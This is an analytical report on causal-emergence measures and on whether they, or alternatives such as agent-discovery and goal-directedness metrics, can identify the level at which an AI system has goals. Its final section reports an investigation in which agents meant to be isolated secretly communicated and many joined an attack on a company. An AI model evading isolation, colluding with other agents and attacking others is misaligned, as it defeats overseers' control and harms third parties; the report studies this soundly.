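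Σ π(A) T̂(A,B) over all groups A = Σ πᵢ p(i,j) over all i, and all j in B = π(B)

A walker on a small network has usually settled into its long-run frequencies well before 500 steps, so little is left to detect by then.

The motor that can be cool, hot or burnt out shows the problem if someone replaces a burnt-out motor with a cool one at the next step. In the long run, a working motor is cool nine times in ten. Merging cool and hot gives a working motor a 0.02 chance of burning out at each step, which correctly predicts the chance that the motor is burnt out after 500 steps. But the true chance of burning out at each step is 0 for a cool motor and 0.2 for a hot one, so the merged model passes the check without being dynamically consistent.

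### Protein networks across the tree of life

Klein, Hoel and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution and emergence*, applied the method to the protein interaction networks of 1,840 species. Each node is a protein, and a link means that two proteins can interact, for example by binding. The data covered 1,539 species of bacteria, 111 of archaea and 190 of eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

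Average effectiveness was 0.77 for bacteria and 0.72 for eukaryotes. Grouping proteins raised EI more in eukaryotes, even after the researchers allowed for network size. Across species, the gain correlated with evolutionary distance from the root of the tree of life (r = 0.46).

Klein and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the certainty paradox. A network with specific connections transmits signals reliably but breaks easily if it loses a protein, while a network with redundant connections is robust but unreliable. They propose that evolution avoided this trade-off by making the small scale redundant and the large scale reliable. To test this, they removed proteins at random and measured how far each network fell apart. On their scale of resilience, the proteins that the algorithm had grouped averaged 0.543 and the others 0.331.

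The resilience result may add less than it seems. A walker inside a densely linked cluster has many possible next steps, so grouping the cluster tends to remove a lot of uncertainty. A dense cluster is also hard to break up. Both findings could therefore follow from some proteins having densely connected neighbors, and neither shows that natural selection favored a reliable large scale.

Klein and colleagues assumed that a protein was equally likely to bind to any of its known partners. They acknowledge that the real probabilities depend on things like how much of each protein a cell contains, and that knowing them could change the analysis, although the pattern held when they tried other link weights. As a control, they randomized the links while keeping roughly the same number for each protein. The randomized networks had at most 3% of the original causal emergence, so the result depends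 on how the links are arranged. But randomizing also destroys any pattern that biologists created by studying some protein families more thoroughly than others, so this control can't rule out that bias.

### Gene models that learn

The other line of work starts from learning in gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes whose products switch one another on and off. In *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory*, Biswas, Manicka and colleagues (2021) predicted from computer models that such networks can undergo Pavlovian conditioning. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that had often come with food. Similarly, a stimulus that initially has no effect on a gene network could come to trigger a response if it repeatedly occurs together with one that does. Biswas and colleagues suggest this might help doctors use powerful drugs that have bad side effects.

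Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, found that conditioning simulated gene regulatory networks raised their causal emergence, as scored by a synergy measure. After training, a model's genes carried more joint information about the future, but this doesn't identify a level of description at which the memory exists. The researchers suggested a possible feedback loop between learning and emergence, and went on to look for something similar in artificial agents.

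### Neural networks in training

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) did use EI in an earlier study of neural networks, *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*. They measured the EI of individual layers by feeding them random activations and computing how much information the output carried about the input. They tracked EI during training and split it into how well the connections transmit a change and how much they interfere with one another. This showed how a layer's causal structure develops, but they did not compare a detailed and a coarse description of the same network.

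Later work mostly uses synergy. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2026) reports a link in both directions between causal emergence and how well reservoir computers predict. These are recurrent networks in which training usually changes only the output connections. Networks wired like the human brain did no better than randomly wired ones, which suggests that the models leave out important aspects of how brains compute.

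Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, ran the largest experiment of this kind. They trained reinforcement learning agents on six tasks. The simplest was keeping a pendulum upright, and the others included landing a spacecraft, making simulated robots walk, and surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They used two families of training algorithm and two architectures, a feed-forward network and a recurrent network with memory.

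They trained each combination ten times from different random seeds, for a million steps per run. At regular checkpoints they froze the network and recorded it on ten test episodes. With 6 tasks, 2 algorithms, 2 architectures, 10 seeds, 21 checkpoints and 10 episodes, this makes 50,400 episodes. (A million steps divided into 21 checkpoints means one every 50,000 steps, although Pigozzi and Levin give the interval as 5,000.)

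They measured a hidden layer of 64 units that turns the agent's observations into a form the rest of the network uses to choose an action. For each episode, they computed the total synergy in this layer over time and compared it with the reward the agent earned.

### What "alignment" with reward means

Pigozzi and Levin's "alignment" involves more than a simple correlation between emergence and reward. They described the shape of the series of emergence scores with features such as its trend, spread and number of peaks. They compressed these features into two numbers, so that the series became a path in a plane, and fitted a linear model to predict reward from position in the plane. The model's coefficients w point in the direction in which predicted reward rises fastest.

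Global alignment is the cosine of the angle between w and the straight line from the start of the path, e₀, to its end, e_T:

global alignment = w · (e_T − e₀) / (|w| |e_T − e₀|)

The cosine is 1 if the path leads straight toward higher reward, 0 if it leads sideways and −1 if it leads the opposite way. Local alignment is the average of this cosine over the individual steps of the path.

| Task | Global alignment | Local alignment |
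|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Lunar lander | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-legged robot, 2D | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Two-legged robot, 3D | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Crafter | −0.95 | 0.00 |

Pigozzi and Levin conclude that causal emergence follows long-term improvement in reward, but not its short-term fluctuations. They suggest that the negative value for Crafter may come from the longer exploration the game requires.

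The long-term result is weaker than it looks. Since the model is linear, w · (e_T − e₀) is the reward it predicts at the end minus the reward it predicts at the start. Global alignment is therefore positive whenever the fitted model predicts an improvement, as it probably would for most quantities that drift while an agent learns. Pigozzi and Levin removed the linear effect of time to guard against this, and the scores were significantly higher than those from random projections. But large cosines are common in two dimensions, where a random direction has a cosine above 0.7 or below −0.7 with any fixed direction about half the time.

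More importantly, they computed the same alignment for five standard measures of the hidden layer, including its entropy, its autocorrelation and the size of its activations. The scores for causal emergence weren't significantly different from those for the standard measures, so what global alignment detects isn't specific to emergence. A high score also doesn't mean that emergence rose with reward. The path records several features of the series, so an agent could score high even if its emergence fell as it improved.

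### Predicting the final reward

Pigozzi and Levin trained a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict an agent's final reward from the first 20% of its training. Causal emergence predicted the reward better than any of the five standard measures on all six tasks.

When the forest used all five standard measures together, its forecasts were better than those from causal emergence alone on four tasks, about the same on one and worse on one. Adding causal emergence to the five improved the forecasts on three tasks and did not worsen them on the others. Pigozzi and Levin interpret causal emergence as a compact summary of several weaker signals, but this fits poorly with their finding that it was almost unrelated to each of those signals. On any task, at most 6% of runs showed a significant correlation between causal emergence and a given measure,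 and chance alone would produce about 5%.

None of the five measures was the reward itself. Early reward is the obvious baseline, because an agent that does well early in training may well do well at the end. There were also only 40 runs per task, ten for each combination of algorithm and architecture. If some combinations usually end up with higher rewards, a forest could predict the final reward by identifying the combination from the hidden layer, without any information about how well learning was going.

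The word "causal" is also a problem for the feed-forward agents, whose hidden layer has no memory. Its activations depend only on the current observation, so they can affect the next moment's activations only through the agent's action and the simulated world. A measure of how well the layer's activations predict their own future is therefore partly a measure of the pendulum or the robot. Pigozzi and Levin found no significant difference in alignment between the feed-forward and recurrent agents, as one might expect if the score mostly reflected the environment.

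Pigozzi and Levin accept that their results can't show whether emergence drives learning. They plan to intervene on emergence to see whether learning changes, and to test more complex architectures and tasks. So far, the experiment supports only the conclusion that the synergy of a hidden layer early in training contains some information about how well the agent will eventually do.

### Groups of language-model agents

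Christoph Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used synergy to test whether a group of language-model agents is more than a collection of individuals. The agents played a guessing game without communicating and with only minimal feedback about the group's result. Groups with no special instructions showed strong synergy over time but little coordination between agents. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them. When Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do, their guesses began to complement one another.

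In the first of these findings, synergy alone didn't show that the agents were working as a team. The agents in a group all react to the same feedback, which can make their joint behavior predictable even if no agent takes account of any other, so Riedl needed further tests. The comparison between instructions is better evidence, because Riedl assigned the instructions at random.

### Estimating the scores from data

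Of these studies, only three compute EI, and only Klein's two compare it across levels, as the theory of causal emergence requires.

| Study | Score | States or parts | Source of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Hoel | EI at two levels | Nodes, as positions of a walker | Weights of the links |
| Klein and colleagues | EI at two levels | Proteins, as positions of a walker | Equal chance for each partner |
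| Marrow and colleagues | EI of single layers | Activations of units | Random inputs to the layer |
| Pigozzi and colleagues | Synergy | Genes | Simulated activity |
| Pigozzi and Levin | Synergy | Two averages of 64 units | Recorded activity |
| Riedl | Synergy | Agents | Recorded guesses |

The main obstacle to using EI on measured systems is obtaining the transition matrix. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) notes that the original framework covers only Markov chains with discrete states and time steps, and extends it to continuous states with linear dynamics. The matrix can be hard to estimate for discrete systems too. A layer of 64 on/off units has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, too many for any experiment to visit each one even once.

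Too little data makes a system look more orderly than it is. If a researcher observes only one transition out of each state in the noisy eight-state chain, every state seems to have only one possible successor. The estimated EI is then about 2.35 bits on average, although the true value is 0.544. The two-state description still has an EI of 1 bit, which is less than 2.35, so the causal emergence disappears from the estimate.

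Noisy instruments have the opposite effect. Yuan and colleagues note that the noise in biological data can come from measurement as well as from the system. Imagine a four-state system that always stays in its current state, which gives it an EI of 2 bits. If the instrument can't tell the first three states apart and reports one of them at random, the recorded data look exactly like Hoel's four-state noisy chain, with an EI of 0.81 bits. Grouping those three states raises the EI to 1 bit, so a careful analyst would report causal emergence that came entirely from the instrument.

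### Gaussian variables and two halves

The joint probabilities that synergy measures need are also hard to estimate for continuous variables. Pigozzi and Levin, like many others, assume that the variables follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The mutual information between two variables then depends only on their correlation ρ:

I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

This makes the calculation easy, but it detects only linear relationships. For example, it misses the synergy in the two light switches whose matching persists from one minute to the next. Neither switch's position correlates with either switch's later position, so the Gaussian formulas give 0 bits of synergy, while the true figure is 0.531 bits. Gaussian systems can have synergy too, for instance if one variable helps to subtract the noise from another, but of a narrower kind.

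Pigozzi and Levin first transformed each unit's activations to bring them closer to a Gaussian distribution, but 28.5% of the units still failed a test for being Gaussian, where about 5% would fail by chance. They also tested each unit separately, and variables that are each Gaussian can still be related in non-Gaussian ways.

An information decomposition of 64 units would have far too many terms, so Pigozzi and Levin split the layer into two parts, trying to minimize the information the parts share, and averaged the activity of the units in each. The synergy they report is between these two averages. If half the units in one part become more active and the other half become less active by the same amount, the average stays the same and the measure doesn't detect the change.

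Synergy also depends on the choice of parts. Replacing the 64 units with 64 mixtures of them, and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate, would not change the agent's behavior but would generally change the synergy.

### What the newer estimators improve

Because Rosas and colleagues' Ψ counts shared information repeatedly, it often misses emergence in large groups. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the excess back. If V is a feature of the whole and R is the information that all n parts share about its future, the first correction is

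corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) R

Suppose ten lamps all copy one switch that never moves, and V is whether the lamps are on. V carries 1 bit of information about its own future, and so does each lamp, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. The lamps share the same bit, so the correction adds 9 and gives 0, which is right because there is no synergy. Further corrections account for information shared by smaller groups, but require increasing amounts of computation.

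Sas and colleagues tested the correction on the simulated flock that Rosas and colleagues had used. When the birds didn't avoid each other, the original score was −1.39 and the corrected score was 0.66. With moderate avoidance, the correction raised the score only from 0.63 to 0.78. They then used recordings of six groups of ten ayu, a Japanese river fish, swimming in a shallow tank. There, the correction raised the average score from about zero to 0.98.

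The correction fixes a real error, but it makes the score depend on how R is defined. Sas and colleagues set R to the smallest amount of information that any single part has about V's future, which, like Williams and Beer's definition, can count independent information as shared. With the center of mass as V, this can give positive scores even when the parts are independent. Suppose ten fish move independently, and each fish's position has a correlation of 0.9 with its position one step earlier. If the positions are Gaussian, the original score for the center of mass is already 0.59 bits, and the correction raises it to 1.14. Showing that the ayu coordinate would require comparing them with something like an artificial school assembled from fish in different tanks.

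The flock with moderately spaced birds was the most emergent on the original score. Sas and colleagues found that with the complete correction, the rigid flock scores highest and the score falls as the birds spread out, but they recommend exploring more settings before drawing a firm conclusion. Until researchers agree on how to count shared information, two of them could analyze the same recordings and disagree about which group of animals, or which neural network, is more emergent.

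## Could causal emergence settle the level at which an AI system has goals?

Even if researchers agreed on how to count shared information, a high score at some level would not show that a system has goals at that level. Showing that would take a further argument with three premises.

1. A measure of causation picks out one level at which to describe the system.
2. The system's goals are the goal-like variables of that level.
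3. For this AI system, the level contains a goal-like variable, such as a state that stays the same while the system's actions vary to suit it.
4. Therefore the system has that goal, whoever is describing it.

If the argument worked, it would settle cases like the actor-critic system without relying on an interpreter.

The numbered argument applies to AI systems a general claim that Hoel has made about agents. He told Quanta Magazine that causal emergence is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real". His essay *Agent Above, Atom Below* argues that agents, along with their intentions and goals, causally emerge from the physics underneath them. On this view, a causal model of an agent at the level of atoms always fits badly.

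### One goal, many routes

The best case for the argument starts from the fact that an agent can reach one goal in many ways. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program. Let state 1 be a working program, states 2 to 7 be broken versions that the agent can repair, and state 8 be an abandoned task. The agent ends up with a working program from any of the first seven states, and an abandoned task stays abandoned.

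This is the merging chain, so the eight-state description has 0.544 bits of EI and the two-state description, which records only whether the agent has abandoned the task, has 1 bit. The outcome depends on whether the agent is still pursuing the repair, not on which broken version it started from.

Hoel drew a similar connection in an online discussion of his essay. He suggested that purposeful actions, unlike other actions, are deterministic and path-independent, so they lead to the same end by whatever route. He also described a more general "causal fitting", in which a causal relationship decays immediately at the microscale but stays stable at the macroscale. He expects systems that pursue ends to be especially prone to causal emergence, though he denies that this gives purpose any "grand meaning".

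This is a good reason to expect goal-directed systems to show causal emergence. But the argument depends on inferring goals from emergence, and the strength of that inference depends on how often systems without goals also show emergence. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, which is as path-independent as any purposeful action. Klein and colleagues found causal emergence in protein networks, and few people would say that these networks have goals.

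### A toy agent

A very small agent is enough to state the problem exactly. The example and its calculations are new to this report and use Hoel's definitions of the scores. The agent moves between two cells, left and right. It has a position x and a fixed goal bit g that names one of the cells. At each step, regardless of its current position, it goes to the cell g names with probability 0.9 and to the other cell with probability 0.1.

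| Goal and position now | Goal left, at left next | Goal left, at right next | Goal right, at left next | Goal right, at right next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal left, at left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal left, at right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal right, at left | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Goal right, at right | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the experimenter sets the four states equally often, the next states have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, with an entropy of 1.469 bits. Each row has an entropy of 0.469 bits. EI is the difference, 1 bit, and CP, in its information-theoretic form, is 0.5. Grouping the states by goal gives two macrostates that each lead to themselves, so EI is still 1 bit and CP is 1. Grouping them by position makes both EI and CP 0, because the present position has no effect on the next one.

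This looks like a success for the argument, because CP is highest at the level that leaves out the agent's wandering and keeps its goal. The four-state description and the goal level have the same EI, so there is no emergence under the first version of the theory. But CP doubles to 1 at the goal level, and no other grouping has a CP of 1.

We can now replace the goal bit with a label that also never changes but affects nothing, so the agent moves to a random cell at every step. The next states are then equally likely, with an entropy of 2 bits, and each row has an entropy of 1 bit.

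| Description | Agent with a goal: EI (bits) | Agent with a goal: CP | Inert label: EI (bits) | Inert label: CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Grouped by g | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grouped by x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every score in the table is the same for both systems. If the agent moves to the cell specified by g with probability p, then for any p the randomness of the move adds the same amount to the entropy of the next state as to the entropy of each row, and the two cancel. An agent that seeks its cell, one that avoids it nine times in ten and one that ignores it all get the same three pairs of scores. The scores therefore pick out a variable that persists, whether or not it affects the agent's moves.

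The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the agent gets a new random goal at every step, as a system might get a new task from each user, and also has a serial number, 0 or 1, that never changes and has no effect. The goal still sends the agent to the right cell nine times in ten. But grouping the states by goal gives a CP of 0, because the present goal doesn't predict the next one, while grouping them by serial number gives a CP of 1.

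Closure doesn't help here. The label and the serial number each predict their own futures perfectly, so both levels are self-contained.

A defender of the argument could fairly answer that premise 3 requires a goal-like variable, and an inert label isn't one. But then we need a criterion other than the score to identify goal-like variables. An obvious fix is to measure how much g affects the next position. This effect is 0.531 bits for the agent and 0 for the label.

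Even this isn't enough. Suppose a tray with two cells holds a marble and is permanently tilted, either left or right. A machine shakes the tray every minute, and nine times in ten the marble lands in the lower cell. If g is the direction of the tilt and x is the marble's position, the transition matrix is the same as the agent's. So no measure computed from the matrix alone can distinguish an agent with a goal from a marble on a tilted tray.

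### What makes a variable a goal?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a criterion that can tell the two apart. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe can reduce the flow of water as well as a plumber could, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

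Suppose someone installs chutes that carry anything heading left into the right-hand cell and anything heading right into the left-hand cell. An agent that learns about the chutes will head the other way and reach its goal as often as before, but the marble will keep rolling downhill and end up in the wrong cell. EI and CP measure the effects of setting a system's state, while this test changes the rules that connect the states and checks whether the system's own rule changes in response.

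Kenton and colleagues also test which variable is the goal. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right, and slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, and the mouse knows this, it heads left. It would also switch sides if the ice changed so that the mouse usually slipped.

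If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to care how slippery the ice is and would stop adapting to it. Its position therefore matters only as a means to the cheese. The mouse's response doesn't depend on anything that getting the cheese leads to, so Kenton and colleagues' algorithm labels getting the cheese as the goal.

A thermostat alone doesn't meet this criterion, because it wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, a reinforcement learning system usually stops adapting once training ends, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. A language model is harder to classify, because its weights are fixed after training but it can read about a change in its instructions and adjust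 at once. If the agent is the model together with its training, then the goal belongs to that larger system, and no coarse-graining of the model alone will capture it.

The criterion doesn't choose a level either. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in the actor-critic system when they use detailed variables and one when they use fewer, and they accept both descriptions as accurate. Which variables count as decisions and which as goals depends on what the modeler includes. If the modeler leaves out the cheese, for example, the mouse's position looks like its goal. Kenton and colleagues add that the choice of coarse-graining may affect whether the algorithm finds an agent at all.

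MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a graded criterion based on Dennett's stance. A decision is goal-directed toward a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, to the extent that the hypothesis of optimizing that function predicts the decision. The calculation has three steps. First, for every degree of competence, find the most random behavior that achieves it. For a single choice this gives

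P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the choice)

where β is 0 for random behavior and grows with competence. Next, pick the β whose predictions fit the observed behavior best. Finally, subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess. MacDermott and colleagues call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

For the toy agent, let the utility be +1 in the cell that g names and −1 in the other. The best fit is β = ln 3, which gives the named cell probability 0.9. The average log-probability of the agent's moves is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325, against ln ½ = −0.693 for a uniform guess, so MEG is 0.368 nats (0.531 bits). In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8 has an MEG of 0.19 nats, and one that always does has 0.69.

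With the inert label, the moves are random and MEG is 0, so this measure separates the two systems that EI and CP could not. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG is always 0 if the decision can't affect the utility. But MEG is based on behavior, so the marble also gets 0.368 if one treats its movement as a decision. The agent that avoids its cell nine times in ten gets the same score, because MEG doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a sign.

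### Goal scores favor fine detail

Computing MEG at every level and picking the highest favors finer levels. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this kind of search when the goal is unknown, by considering the utility functions over a chosen set of variables and taking the one that best predicts behavior. But every utility function over a coarse variable is also a utility function over the finer variable beneath it, so the finer variable can never score lower.

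Suppose an agent can move to any of four cells, two on the left and two on the right, and wants only to be on the right. If it picks randomly between the two right-hand cells, MEG is 1 bit whether the target is the half or the exact cell. If it always picks the nearer one, MEG is still 1 bit for the half but 2 bits for the exact cell, so the measure favors a narrower goal than the one the agent has.

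Something similar happened in an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues. An agent on a 4-by-10 grid had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff, and they widened the region from one square to four. MEG for the true reward fell as the task became easier, since doing well was weaker evidence of trying. MEG for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone.

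In the extreme case, any system whose behavior isn't random is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would therefore tell us little. So MEG and CP tend to err in opposite directions. A coarse-graining that loses no information raises CP, whether or not it is related to goals, while a finer target never lowers MEG. Neither tendency is a reason to think the goal is at the level the measure favors.

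MacDermott and colleagues regard MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and accept that a low value may only mean that nobody measured the right variable. They also warn that the value can change in new situations. They hope to apply MEG to a network's hidden states, which would make it more relevant to the question about levels.

### What should the experimenter set?

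The toy agent has four states and a known transition matrix, but for a real AI system even the first premise is doubtful. Causal Emergence 2.0 already assigns causal contributions to several levels, so it could identify one goal-like variable in the actor, another in the critic and a third in the whole system. Someone could reply that a goal only has to be a real pattern, in the sense Dewhurst uses to interpret causal emergence, but a system can have many real patterns too.

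The choice of interventions is a bigger problem for a language model than for a light switch. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (fragments of words), there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and almost all are gibberish. If an experimenter gave the model each text equally often, the score would describe how the model handles gibberish, and a goal that affects its behavior only in sensible conversations would contribute almost nothing. Setting the network's activations uniformly at random has the same drawback, since most of the resulting states would never arise from any text.

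Researchers who study neural networks usually avoid this by setting part of a network's hidden state only to values that some input could have produced, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. That is more realistic, but the result still depends on which inputs the researcher includes, so a model might seem to have one set of goals on programming tasks and another in conversations about someone's health.

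Realistic interventions also undermine the case for emergence. Sutter and colleagues assume that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. They show that, ignoring rounding, this almost surely holds before training for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and they think it is close to true in practice. If the assumption holds and a researcher sets a layer equally often to each of the n states that n texts produce, each state leads to exactly one state of the next layer, and no two lead to the same one. EI is then log₂ n and CP is 1, the highest possible values, so no coarser description of this step can do better on either score.

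The conclusion is an idealization. Causal emergence could reappear if the researcher rounded the activations or looked only at the network's choice of next word, which is the same for many different texts. But then the supposed level of the goals would depend on which rounding or output the researcher chose.

The search is also computationally infeasible. Twenty on/off units have about a million states, so their transition matrix has about a trillion entries. Someone would have to estimate that matrix first, and then a single run of Jansma and Hoel's sampling algorithm would test about 2 × 10¹⁷ groupings of the states. A layer of a language model has thousands of units, each of which can take many values.

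### Aligning a network with a goal

Researchers usually avoid this search when they apply causal abstraction to neural networks. They guess the high-level variables first and then check whether the network contains them. Suppose the guess is that a network controlling the toy agent stores the goal and then moves toward it. The researcher runs the network on one input that sets the goal to "left" and another that sets it to "right", then copies the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the goal from the second run into the first. If the network now moves right, the swap had the predicted effect. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that turn out as predicted.

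The hidden state rarely has one unit that stands for the goal, so the researcher also trains an alignment map. This is an invertible function that transforms the activations into new variables, one or more of which should behave like the goal. After the swap, the researcher runs the map backward to get activations the network can use. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because they hypothesize that networks store information linearly.

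Sutter and colleagues prove that without that restriction, when the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, given some further assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always give different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it.

So a perfect alignment proves very little about whether a network has goals. One algorithm for the toy agent stores the goal and then moves toward it. Another looks up the right move for each input in a table. They give the same outputs, so both would align perfectly with the same network, although only the first has a goal variable. Maximizing EI or CP over all groupings doesn't remove this freedom, because a grouping can also be an arbitrarily complicated function of the activations.

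The problem also appears in experiments. In one, Sutter and colleagues had language models name the recipient in sentences where two people appear and one then gives something to the other. The algorithm they tested has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The models came from the Pythia suite and had 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the larger ones learned the task, but with a flexible map the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size.

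For the largest model, a flexible map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, while a linear map came close only once training was complete. The linear map therefore reflected what the model had learned much better. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the tempting conclusion that the information is stored linearly. They also found that a linear map sometimes did better than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

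The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but a researcher with limited data may not find it. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting. A map they trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another set. In a separate task, accuracy for one of their three algorithms stayed near 50% even with the flexible map, which they attribute to the map being too small.

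These failures suggest testing whether a map that researchers learned in one set of situations still locates the goal in quite different ones. Passing this test would be much better evidence than a perfect alignment in the original situations. The inert label would fail it, because swapping the label changes nothing that the agent does. But the test checks an existing guess about a goal, and a researcher who looked for the goal at a different level might also find a map that passes.

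### One agent or a group?

The question about levels also arises when many AI systems work together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the "collective".

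Attributing to each agent in such a group the goal of passing its own task explains why it would look for help. Attributing a shared goal to the group better explains why an agent would accept a risk of failing so that others can learn. On Dennett's view, an observer can use both attributions, each where it predicts well.

Choosing between them with a causal score would be hard, because the comparison would have to start from a joint description of all the agents. Even if each had only two states, 1,200 agents would have about 10³⁶¹ joint states. Measuring synergy among the agents wouldn't settle the matter either, since Riedl's experiment showed that agents reacting to the same feedback can have joint patterns without working as a team.

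Kenton and colleagues' algorithm has trouble here too. In one of their examples, a person and a robot have the same utility, and the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. They consider this a mistake and hope to correct it, perhaps by taking into account what each party remembers of its earlier decisions and the information it had when making them.

Their basic idea still suggests an experiment. Researchers could change the payoffs in a harmless simulation so that helping the group lowers an agent's own score, and make sure the agents know this. If the agents stop helping, their cooperation was a means to their own ends. If they continue, and adjust their help as the group's needs change, that is evidence of a shared goal. Researchers could do this without deciding which level has the highest EI.
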